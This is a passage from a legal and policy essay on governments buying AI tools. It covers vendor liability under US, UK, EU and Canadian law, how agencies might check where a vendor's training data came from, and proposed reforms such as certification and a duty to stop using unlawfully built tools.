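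They blame Part 12 of the federal purchasing regulation, which tells agencies to buy commercial products wherever possible, largely on customary market terms. An agency buying that way has little power to demand training data or audit logs. They propose using Part 15, under which agencies negotiate terms, for AI that supports decisions subject to the APA, but this would be slower. Part 12 may also be less rigid than they suggest, since the GSA clause now adds AI terms to commercial contracts, although none of those terms cover the origin of training data.

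The argument against an agency's decision would be strongest if the agency adopted a model's recommendation and could not explain it. It would be weaker if officials gave sound reasons of their own, because courts mainly examine an agency's stated reasons and the record behind them. Whether the developer obtained its data lawfully matters little to this argument, since a model trained on pirated textbooks could still help an agency reach a well-reasoned decision.

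State law can offer similar claims. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the use of an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care. The case was about whether the state had given proper public notice before adopting the algorithm, so the claimants did not have to prove that it was inaccurate.

### When a vendor counts as the state

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so Cahoo could sue FAST and CSG under section 1983 only if they counted as state actors. A company does not become a state actor merely because it depends on public contracts, but in 2022 the Eastern District of Michigan held that both companies qualified because they were "entwined" with the agency. Their employees worked alongside state employees, used state email addresses and took direction from a state manager. FAST sought the agency's approval for its work, and CSG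 led teams that included state staff.

The companies also argued that the agency alone had caused the harm. CSG had recommended averaging earnings and had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. It had also recommended clearer questionnaires and review by a human examiner, but the agency ignored both suggestions. In 2021 the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that a jury could still hold CSG responsible, because it was foreseeable that the agency would follow an expert's advice.

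FAST had a better argument, because the agency wrote the rules and had treated silence as fraud before FAST arrived. FAST said it had followed instructions in good faith. The judge replied that this defence is for people who rely on a law that courts later overturn, whereas Michigan law already required agency representatives to examine claims. FAST had also promised that its templates would meet certain federal and state legal requirements. The judge allowed the claims against both companies to proceed.

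The claims were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023, and no reported judgment appears to have ordered either company to pay damages. By then, the vendors had spent six years defending the case.

### Should every AI vendor be a state actor?

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts should treat vendors as state actors when their AI directly influences government decisions. In cases they studied, agencies told courts that they could not explain or correct AI systems bought from vendors. If the agency can't explain the system and nobody can sue the vendor, the person affected has no effective claim against either. Crawford and Schultz compared vendors with other private companies that perform core government functions for the state. They thought that existing tests for state action could cover vendors, and that liability would encourage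 vendors to build systems that meet constitutional requirements.

The Supreme Court has made this difficult. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it limited the "public function" test to powers that governments have traditionally and exclusively exercised, and said that very few qualify. The MiDAS judge said this test, which his appeals court applies to functions such as running elections, played no role in the case, but then relied on unemployment benefits being a power traditionally reserved to the state. His finding is stronger where it rests on how closely the companies worked with the agency. A developer that sells the same chatbot to thousands of customers has no comparable relationship with a benefits office.

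Another objection is that these suits may be unfair to vendors, who may not control how an agency uses their product. A small company might also leave the market or charge more if it had to defend constitutional claims. The objection is persuasive for a company that supplies a general tool with clear warnings, but less so for one that designs the notices, trains the staff and promises legal compliance, as FAST did.

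The proposal would help people in Cahoo's position more than people whose data was used for training, because treating a developer as a state actor during a contract would not make its earlier scraping a constitutional violation.

### Two defences for federal contractors

Federal contractors can use a defence from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company had built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and they washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

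In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court settled what kind of protection this is in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. Immigration detainees in Colorado had sued GEO, the company that ran their detention centre. They said it had forced them to clean common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and had paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO answered that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had directed these policies. The trial judge found that the contract did not require them, and GEO tried to appeal immediately, claiming that it shared the government's immunity.

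All nine justices ruled against GEO, though two wrote separately. Justice Kagan explained that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, which a contractor must establish by showing that it acted lawfully. The defence does not exempt the contractor from trial, so a contractor that loses on this point must normally wait until the case ends to appeal.

Under the ruling, an AI vendor that is sued may have to hand over documents before it can appeal. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect how contractors price risk, so agencies may pay some of the cost through their contracts.

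The *Yearsley* defence would seldom protect a vendor that trained a model on unlawful data, because an agency that buys a finished model has not directed its training. An agency could direct the training of a custom model, but the defence would still fail if the agency had no lawful power to authorise the data collection. A separate copyright rule covers work done with the federal government's consent.

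The second defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and the co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment followed them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

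A vendor of ordinary commercial AI would struggle to meet the first condition, because the agency rarely specifies how to design or train the model. If courts applied *Boyle* to AI, the last condition would be useful, because a vendor that concealed a known danger would lose the defence. But *Boyle* concerns dangerous designs, and a model trained on stolen data can still work safely.

### The people in the training data

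Cahoo knew who had accused her, but other people harmed by a bought system may never learn that it exists. For example, a broker might unlawfully sell a tenant's bank records, which then help train a city's benefits software. An applicant whom the software rejects may have a claim about the decision, but usually not about the tenant's records. The tenant's privacy has been violated, but the tenant has received no decision to challenge.

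If the tenant did find out, a federal court would first consider standing. The tenant would have to show a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for damages over those flags. The other 6,332 could not, because the false information had stayed in the company's files. By analogy, a city could argue that the tenant has suffered no concrete injury if the model never reveals the tenant's records.

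The tenant has a better case against the broker or the vendor, which took or copied the records. The harm is hard to trace to the city because the breach came before the purchase and would have happened without it. It is also hard to remedy by suing the city, since an order to stop using the software would not restore the tenant's privacy. People in a face-search database are in a better position to sue, because the software compares their faces with new photographs at every search and may show their pictures to police.

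Clearview has had to compensate people whose faces are in its database, but its police customers have not. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue companies, but not state and local agencies. In 2025 a federal judge approved a nationwide settlement, based partly on that law, which gave the people in the database a claim to 23% of Clearview's value. They will receive more if the company prospers, which depends largely on selling searches of their faces to governments.

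### Keeping the evidence out of a criminal trial

A defendant whom police identified with an unlawfully built tool might ask the judge to exclude the evidence. In the United States, that request would probably fail if the vendor's data collection were the only problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and since *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to use material that private people stole on their own initiative. The amendment does apply if the private party was acting as the government's agent, but Clearview scraped photographs for its own business.

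Defendants also cannot get evidence excluded because the government violated someone else's rights. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working with federal tax agents took a banker's briefcase so that the agents could photograph its contents. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the documents against one of the bank's customers because the briefcase wasn't his. A defendant whom police identified using a model trained on other people's photographs would be in a similar position. Courts also rarely exclude evidence over breaches of a privacy statute unless the statute provides for it.

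Defendants have better arguments about what the police did. They can challenge a search warrant if officers obtained it by knowingly or recklessly misleading a judge about a face match. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's historical location records from a phone company. Courts have not settled whether police also need a warrant to buy similar data from a broker.

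English judges can exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair, but not merely because it was obtained illegally. In *R v Khan* (1996), the House of Lords allowed a recording from a listening device that police had attached to a house without its owner's knowledge. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the police had violated Khan's privacy but that his trial had been fair. In the EU, national law largely decides what evidence is admissible. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about mass retention of phone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that courts must disregard unlawfully obtained evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, it concerns a field unfamiliar to judges, and it is likely to dominate the findings of fact. Evidence from a secret face-matching system might meet that test, but no court appears to have applied the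 test to such a system because of how its vendor obtained the data.

### Review and compensation in Britain and the EU

People in Britain and the EU can take action against an agency in two main ways. They can challenge its decision or policy in court, which in England means judicial review, or they can claim compensation under the GDPR for unlawful use of their data. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

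| | Judicial review in England | Data protection claim in the UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring it? | Anyone with a sufficient interest | A person who suffered damage from a breach |
| What must they prove? | The agency acted unlawfully | A breach, damage and a link between them |
| How soon? | Promptly, and normally within three months | Usually several years, depending on national law |
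| What can they get? | An order cancelling the decision, or a declaration; seldom money | Compensation, and often an order to comply |

Judicial review suits someone like Bridges, who wanted the police to change how they used face recognition, but it suits the tenant less well. English courts do not require the same proof of personal injury as US federal courts, but the three-month deadline for bringing a claim may pass before anyone outside the agency knows how the vendor trained its software.

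A data protection claim can cover distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must show that a breach caused them damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about hackers who had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that fear of future misuse can count as damage. In 2025, under the separate data protection rules for EU institutions, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 because one of its websites had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States.

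Amounts this small make individual cases not worth their cost, and group claims are difficult in Britain. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the claimant had not proved damage to each of them. That case concerned an older law, but it still discourages similar claims. In 2025 the Court of Appeal made individual claims somewhat easier by ruling that the current rules set no minimum level of seriousness.

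The tenant has a claim against the city only if the city's model still contains the tenant's records, and only for the city's own use of them. Where the city and vendor are both responsible for harm from the same processing, each is liable for the full amount. The tenant can therefore collect all of it from either one, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. Exemptions from fines, such as Germany's for public bodies, do not remove this liability.

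## What would an adequate check of a vendor involve, and who could carry it out?

People whose data a vendor took unlawfully can rarely recover anything from the agency that bought the product, which makes the agency's checks before buying important. No law sets out a complete check of a vendor's data, but regulators have described parts of one. Canada's Privacy Commissioner wants police to know what a vendor collects, from where and on what legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants buyers of AI models to consider the source of the data and any ruling against the developer. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for shops and other commercial sites, adds later steps, such as audit clauses, periodic reviews and, when the contract ends, confirmation that the provider has deleted personal information. Under the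 guide, a business that hires an outside provider stays responsible for the system's compliance with privacy law.

### From data sources to an exit plan

Put in order, these pieces make a check of seven steps.

| Step | What a vendor can truthfully supply | Sign that the check has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the data sources and the legal basis for each | A list of sources by type and how it collected each; for another company's model, the model's name and what its developer has published | The answer would fit almost any product |
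| 2. Search for regulators' findings and lawsuits | The cases it knows of against itself and its suppliers | The agency later reads of a case that was public when it signed |
| 3. Obtain documents and a warranty | Licences, privacy assessments and a promise about data it collected itself | The warranty covers only what the vendor knew, or only work under the contract |
| 4. Sample or test the claims | Records that the agency picks at random, or access for testing | The vendor chose the sample, or the test measured only accuracy |
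| 5. Decide and record the reasons | Corrections of fact | The record lists no risks |
| 6. Monitor | Notice of new data sources, new models and new legal cases | The product changed and nobody reopened the file |
| 7. Plan for withdrawal | An export of the agency's data, a notice period and proof of deletion | A regulator rules against the vendor and staff cannot work without the product |

Searching for cases takes the least work of any step, but the search has to cover every company in the supply chain. A search under only the reseller's name would miss a ruling against the developer.

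A warranty gives the vendor's lawyers a reason to look at the training data before they sign. But an integrator that has never seen a model's training data cannot honestly promise that someone else collected it lawfully, so a broad warranty from such a company should worry a buyer more than a narrow one.

Sampling can give only limited support to a vendor's claim. Suppose an agency draws 300 records at random from a database and the vendor can show permission for every one. If 1% of the database lacked permission, there would be only about a 5% chance of drawing no such records (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05), so the agency can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. That is reassuring for a library of 5,000 photographs, where 1% is 50 pictures, but 1% of a database of three billion images, roughly what Clearview held in 2021, is 30 million.

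The written decision should also name the events that will reopen it, such as a regulator's finding, a change of model or the contract's renewal. Otherwise monitoring depends on someone remembering the file.

### A face search tool with its own database

Suppose a police force wants a tool like Clearview's, which searches billions of photographs that the vendor copied from the web. Officers would search and see any photographs that were collected unlawfully. The force can ask which sites the vendor copied, whether the people in the pictures agreed, and which law allowed the collection. The vendor can truthfully answer that anyone could view the pictures, but it probably cannot show consent. Where the law requires consent, the force can refuse the tool at that point, after a letter and a few hours of a lawyer's time.

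The first step matters most for the RCMP's purchase of Clearview licences in October 2019. No regulator had ruled on Clearview by then, so a search for regulators' findings would have found nothing, but asking about consent would still have exposed the problem.

Where the scraping is lawful, the force has to go further. It could search for the faces of 50 volunteer officers and follow the links beside each match. This would show what kinds of site the pictures came from, whether the officers had posted them, and whether the tool still held pictures that the original sites had taken down, none of which an accuracy score measures. The test would also give the vendor photos of the officers' faces, so the force would first need the vendor's written promise to delete them.

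Matches stay in case files after a police force cancels its subscription. The force therefore needs a log of every search from the first one onwards, so that it can find the investigations that relied on the tool and inform prosecutors. The RCMP had no complete log of this kind.

The Australian guide's advice on providers would not be enough here. It is meant for places like shops, which enrol the faces they are looking for, and none of its six suggestions is to ask where a provider got its own photographs.

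### An office assistant built on a general model

Suppose a housing department wants an AI assistant that drafts letters and summarises reports. The vendor built it on a large developer's language model, and neither the vendor nor the department can inspect the model's training data.

The vendor can truthfully supply the model's name and version, the developer's training summary where the law requires one, and a full account of any data the vendor added, but it may not offer even that much. Two of the city officials Johnson and colleagues interviewed said vendors had refused to tell them whether training data contained copyrighted works.

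A department that looks for findings against AI developers will turn up many. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) wrote in August that OpenAI's training datasets, which generally came from publicly accessible websites, contained significant amounts of personal information, including medical details and information about children. Authors, publishers and artists have sued most of the large developers. If a single finding or lawsuit were enough to disqualify a model, the department might have nothing to buy. It therefore has to ask what the developer has done since, such as removing the data, retraining the model, paying the owners or appealing.

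The department can test what the assistant reveals. Staff could ask it for the addresses, illnesses and debts of volunteers who have some of these details online, and for passages from a dozen well-known textbooks. They would need to switch off web search, or the assistant might look the answers up. If it produces any of this, the department has found a problem. Otherwise, the department knows only that these questions did not bring the data out. It still doesn't know whether the developer had a right to the data.

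The department should then state plainly in its file that nobody has verified the training data, and explain why it is buying anyway. Good reasons might be that the work is low-risk, that the developer discloses more than its rivals, and that no better-documented product can do the job. The department could forbid staff to ask the assistant about named people. So that it can stop using the assistant if it needs to, it could keep its templates in a form that works with other models and try a second model once a year.

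The agency cannot use the same form for both purchases. Requiring proof of permission for every source would rule out almost every general assistant along with the face search tool. Accepting a published summary and a clean output test instead would allow the assistant but might also allow the face search tool, because a vendor can describe unlawful scraping accurately and still sell a product that works. The agency has to set the standard of proof according to whether the product lets it see or find people, and what it can then do to them.

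The developers that reveal the least about their data face the milder check, because buyers cannot carry out the stricter one. A single department cannot change this, but a large group of customers might.

### Who can complete a checklist?

Governments have tried to turn checks like these into forms that any official can fill in. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined two such checklists in *AI Procurement Checklists*: Canada's directive on automated decisions and a World Economic Forum guide called AI Procurement in a Box. They also spoke to officials who had seen the lists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They found few gaps in the lists. The main problem was that the technical questions need an expert, much as a flight checklist needs a pilot, and governments do not have enough experts.

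A Harvard research group looked for ways to obey the Forum's text while defeating its purpose. Most of them involved reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor selling a tool that decides who gets a vaccine first could report the age, race and sex of the patients in its training data but leave out how many had weak immune systems or worked on the front line. An official who did not know to ask about those groups would be satisfied. Similarly, a vendor asked whether its data was obtained legally could answer that the source was "publicly available" without saying whether it had permission to use the data.

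Officials recognise that vendors' claims are hard to check. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a statistic showing how well a model's predictions fit the data, but she wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) found that US agencies lacked the capacity to evaluate vendors and relied on them to identify bias.

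These studies mostly concern a shortage of technical experts, but much of the work of checking legality requires a privacy or copyright lawyer. Governments already employ such lawyers, but these lawyers seldom review small purchases. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues recommend a legal review of every federal contract that involves AI, chiefly to ensure equity. The lawyer who does that review could also ask about the vendor's data.

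Checklists also miss some purchases. Zick and colleagues describe a city that tested AI cameras in a heavily policed neighbourhood under a contract too small to require full review. Another government bought a welfare case system without knowing that AI would decide the order in which staff saw claims. Free trials are even harder to track. In 2022 a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended that federal institutions disclose free trials of face recognition or other algorithmic tools (House of Commons ETHI Committee, *ETHI Committee Report*). The government replied that a single-use trial involved no acquisition to report, and that it did not plan to publish contracts worth less than $10,000.

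Some guidance sets no clear minimum to check against. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the rules for one way of buying military software let each programme decide what to record about where training data came from. The paper is about whether a system will keep working, but a programme without such records also could not show that its data was lawful.

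Researchers disagree about whether every purchase needs a check. Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, recommend sorting AI tools by risk so that officials can buy the harmless ones quickly. Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, funded their work. Zick and colleagues would check every AI system, if only to establish that its risk is low. The first check could be short, but checking every system is safer for training data, because an agency cannot tell from a product's price or purpose how its developer obtained the data.

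### One review or a hundred?

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 agencies want the same product and each spends 40 hours on its own check, for a total of 4,000 hours. A single shared review could take 400 hours, ten times as long as one agency's check. Each agency would still have to consider its own use of the product, and at 10 hours apiece that would bring the total to 1,400 hours.

Small buyers gain the most from sharing a check. At an assumed $150 an hour, a 40-hour check costs $6,000, which is 40% of what Cameron County in Texas agreed to pay Clearview for a year. It is only 0.6% of the median value of state AI contracts, which the Federation of American Scientists put at about $1 million based on more than 600 contracts. A vendor is also more likely to answer questions when 100 customers ask them together.

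The danger of a shared review is that one mistaken approval spreads to every agency. Suppose 100 agencies are considering a product that contains unlawful data, and that a separate check misses the data 30% of the time while a more thorough shared review misses it 10% of the time. With separate checks, about 30 agencies would approve the product, but some agency would almost certainly notice the problem and could warn the others. With the shared review, an average of ten would approve it, but that average reflects a 10% chance that all 100 would and a 90% chance that none would.

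That comparison makes separate checks look better than they are, because it assumes that agencies make mistakes independently. If 100 officials send the same form to the same vendor and receive the same vague answer, most of them will reach the same wrong conclusion. Reviewers can also make a shared review less risky by publishing their reasons, giving each approval an expiry date and reopening it when any agency objects. Zick and colleagues make a similar argument for publication, because outsiders can catch what even a good expert misses.

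The governments studied had already begun to share expertise. Some had central units that helped other agencies interpret technical answers, and the most advanced units built evaluation tools for many agencies to use. But the units handled only a few AI systems a year and had to persuade agencies to come to them. A shared review also cannot settle every legal question, because scraping that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

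### Writing the duty into law

A Canadian parliamentary committee recommended amending section 4 of the Privacy Act to make institutions ensure that any third party supplying them with personal information acts lawfully. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, welcomed the recommendation in *A Good Start* as a response to surveillance partnerships between companies and the state. Daniel Therrien, then Privacy Commissioner, defended his office's reading of section 4 by arguing that police could otherwise contract out what they could not do themselves (Canadian Lawyer's *Law enforcement use of facial-recognition technology must be limited*).

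The government answered the committee by citing its existing contracting policies and Justice Canada's ongoing review of the Act. A separate, later review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026), made 23 proposals, none of which is a duty to verify. The current Commissioner did not ask for one either when responding in August, although the office had urged Parliament to adopt one in 2021.

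Two of the proposals could still affect the question. One would let people go to the Federal Court over a wider range of privacy violations, so a judge might decide whether section 4 contains the duty. The other would require fewer safeguards for "publicly available" data, which would include data that anyone can buy or subscribe to and data compiled from public sources. The definition excludes data that someone made public unlawfully, but it does not mention data that a vendor collected unlawfully after it was public. Face templates would keep strong protection as sensitive data, but social media posts searched by a tool might not.

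A duty to verify would take agencies roughly the hours described above for each product. The strongest objection is to the word "ensure", because no agency can ensure what a vendor conceals. A duty to take reasonable steps would be fairer, but agencies could reduce it to paperwork. The Canadian version would cover only personal information that an institution obtains, so it might not apply to a model that reveals nobody's data. The EU comes closest to a duty to verify, through the EDPB's reading of the GDPR.

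### Responsibility without fault

A stricter law would hold the agency responsible for unlawful data even after a careful check. Few people propose this outright for AI purchases, though the Canadian Commissioner's 2021 reasoning about the RCMP moved toward it. The United States already has a similar rule for copyright. When a contractor infringes a copyright for the federal government with its consent, the government pays, no matter how carefully anyone checked. Italy's ban on using unlawfully processed personal data also applies whether or not the user knew the processing was unlawful.

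Taxpayers would pay for agency liability, through compensation or through higher prices from vendors that have to offer indemnities. Zick and colleagues give the best argument against making that liability too heavy. Agencies may avoid useful systems or, worse, adopt them while keeping fewer records, for fear that someone will use them in court. They also warn that a process does little for safety if an agency can escape liability just by appearing to follow it. Lawmakers could avoid both results by making an agency stop using unlawful data whether or not it was at fault, but pay compensation only if it had failed to check.

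### Certificates and approved lists

City officials told Johnson and colleagues that they would like someone else to vet AI systems for them, perhaps through independent certification. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues suggest building on the example of FedRAMP, the US programme that lets many agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. The vendor usually pays for the assessment. It often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a small company may not be able to afford.

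Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies already treat security certificates as a sign of a well-run company. Those certificates do not cover the legality of training data. Since 2024, the non-profit Fairly Trained has certified generative AI models whose developers had permission to use the copyrighted works in their training data. Most of the first companies it approved make music, and its certificate does not address privacy law.

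The most serious difficulty with certification is that courts have not settled which kinds of training are lawful. A certifier could avoid this by certifying only facts, such as which data the developer licensed and which it scraped, and leaving each agency's lawyers to decide whether the training was lawful. The certifier would still need records that large developers have so far kept private, and developers may refuse to share them unless major customers insist.

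A central approval list is simpler for buyers, who only have to look up a name. Canada's federal government has kept a list of prequalified AI suppliers since 2019, and companies had to show competence in AI ethics to join it. A list needs permanent staff, and its main weakness is that an approval may stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. An approval also usually covers a whole company, whereas the breach may be in one product. Central reviewers can be as superficial as local ones. The RCMP's vetting programme, for example, provisionally approved Babel X based on brief descriptions and privacy policies.

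### A duty to stop

The last reform would require agencies to stop using a tool after a regulator or court finds that its vendor obtained the data unlawfully. No country appears to have a general rule of this kind. The Dutch regulator came close when it warned that using Clearview was illegal for Dutch organisations, and the EDPB says that buyers cannot ignore such findings. Agencies would have little to do beforehand, because someone else would already have investigated, but they would then have to replace the product and perhaps interrupt a service.

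The strongest objection is that findings can be wrong. Clearview is still seeking to appeal in Canada. And if a foreign regulator's decision could trigger the duty, that regulator could in effect shut down a service in another country. A workable law would probably count only decisions that were made by authorities in the agency's own country and that no court has suspended. It might give a benefits office more time to find a replacement than it gives a police force whose search tool is optional.

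A duty to stop using a product after a regulator's finding can take effect too late. The RCMP had already lost access to Clearview when Canadian regulators announced their finding, so only a duty to check first could have prevented its searches. The housing department cannot verify its assistant's training data in advance, but it can read a regulator's finding when it comes, so a duty to stop could help there.
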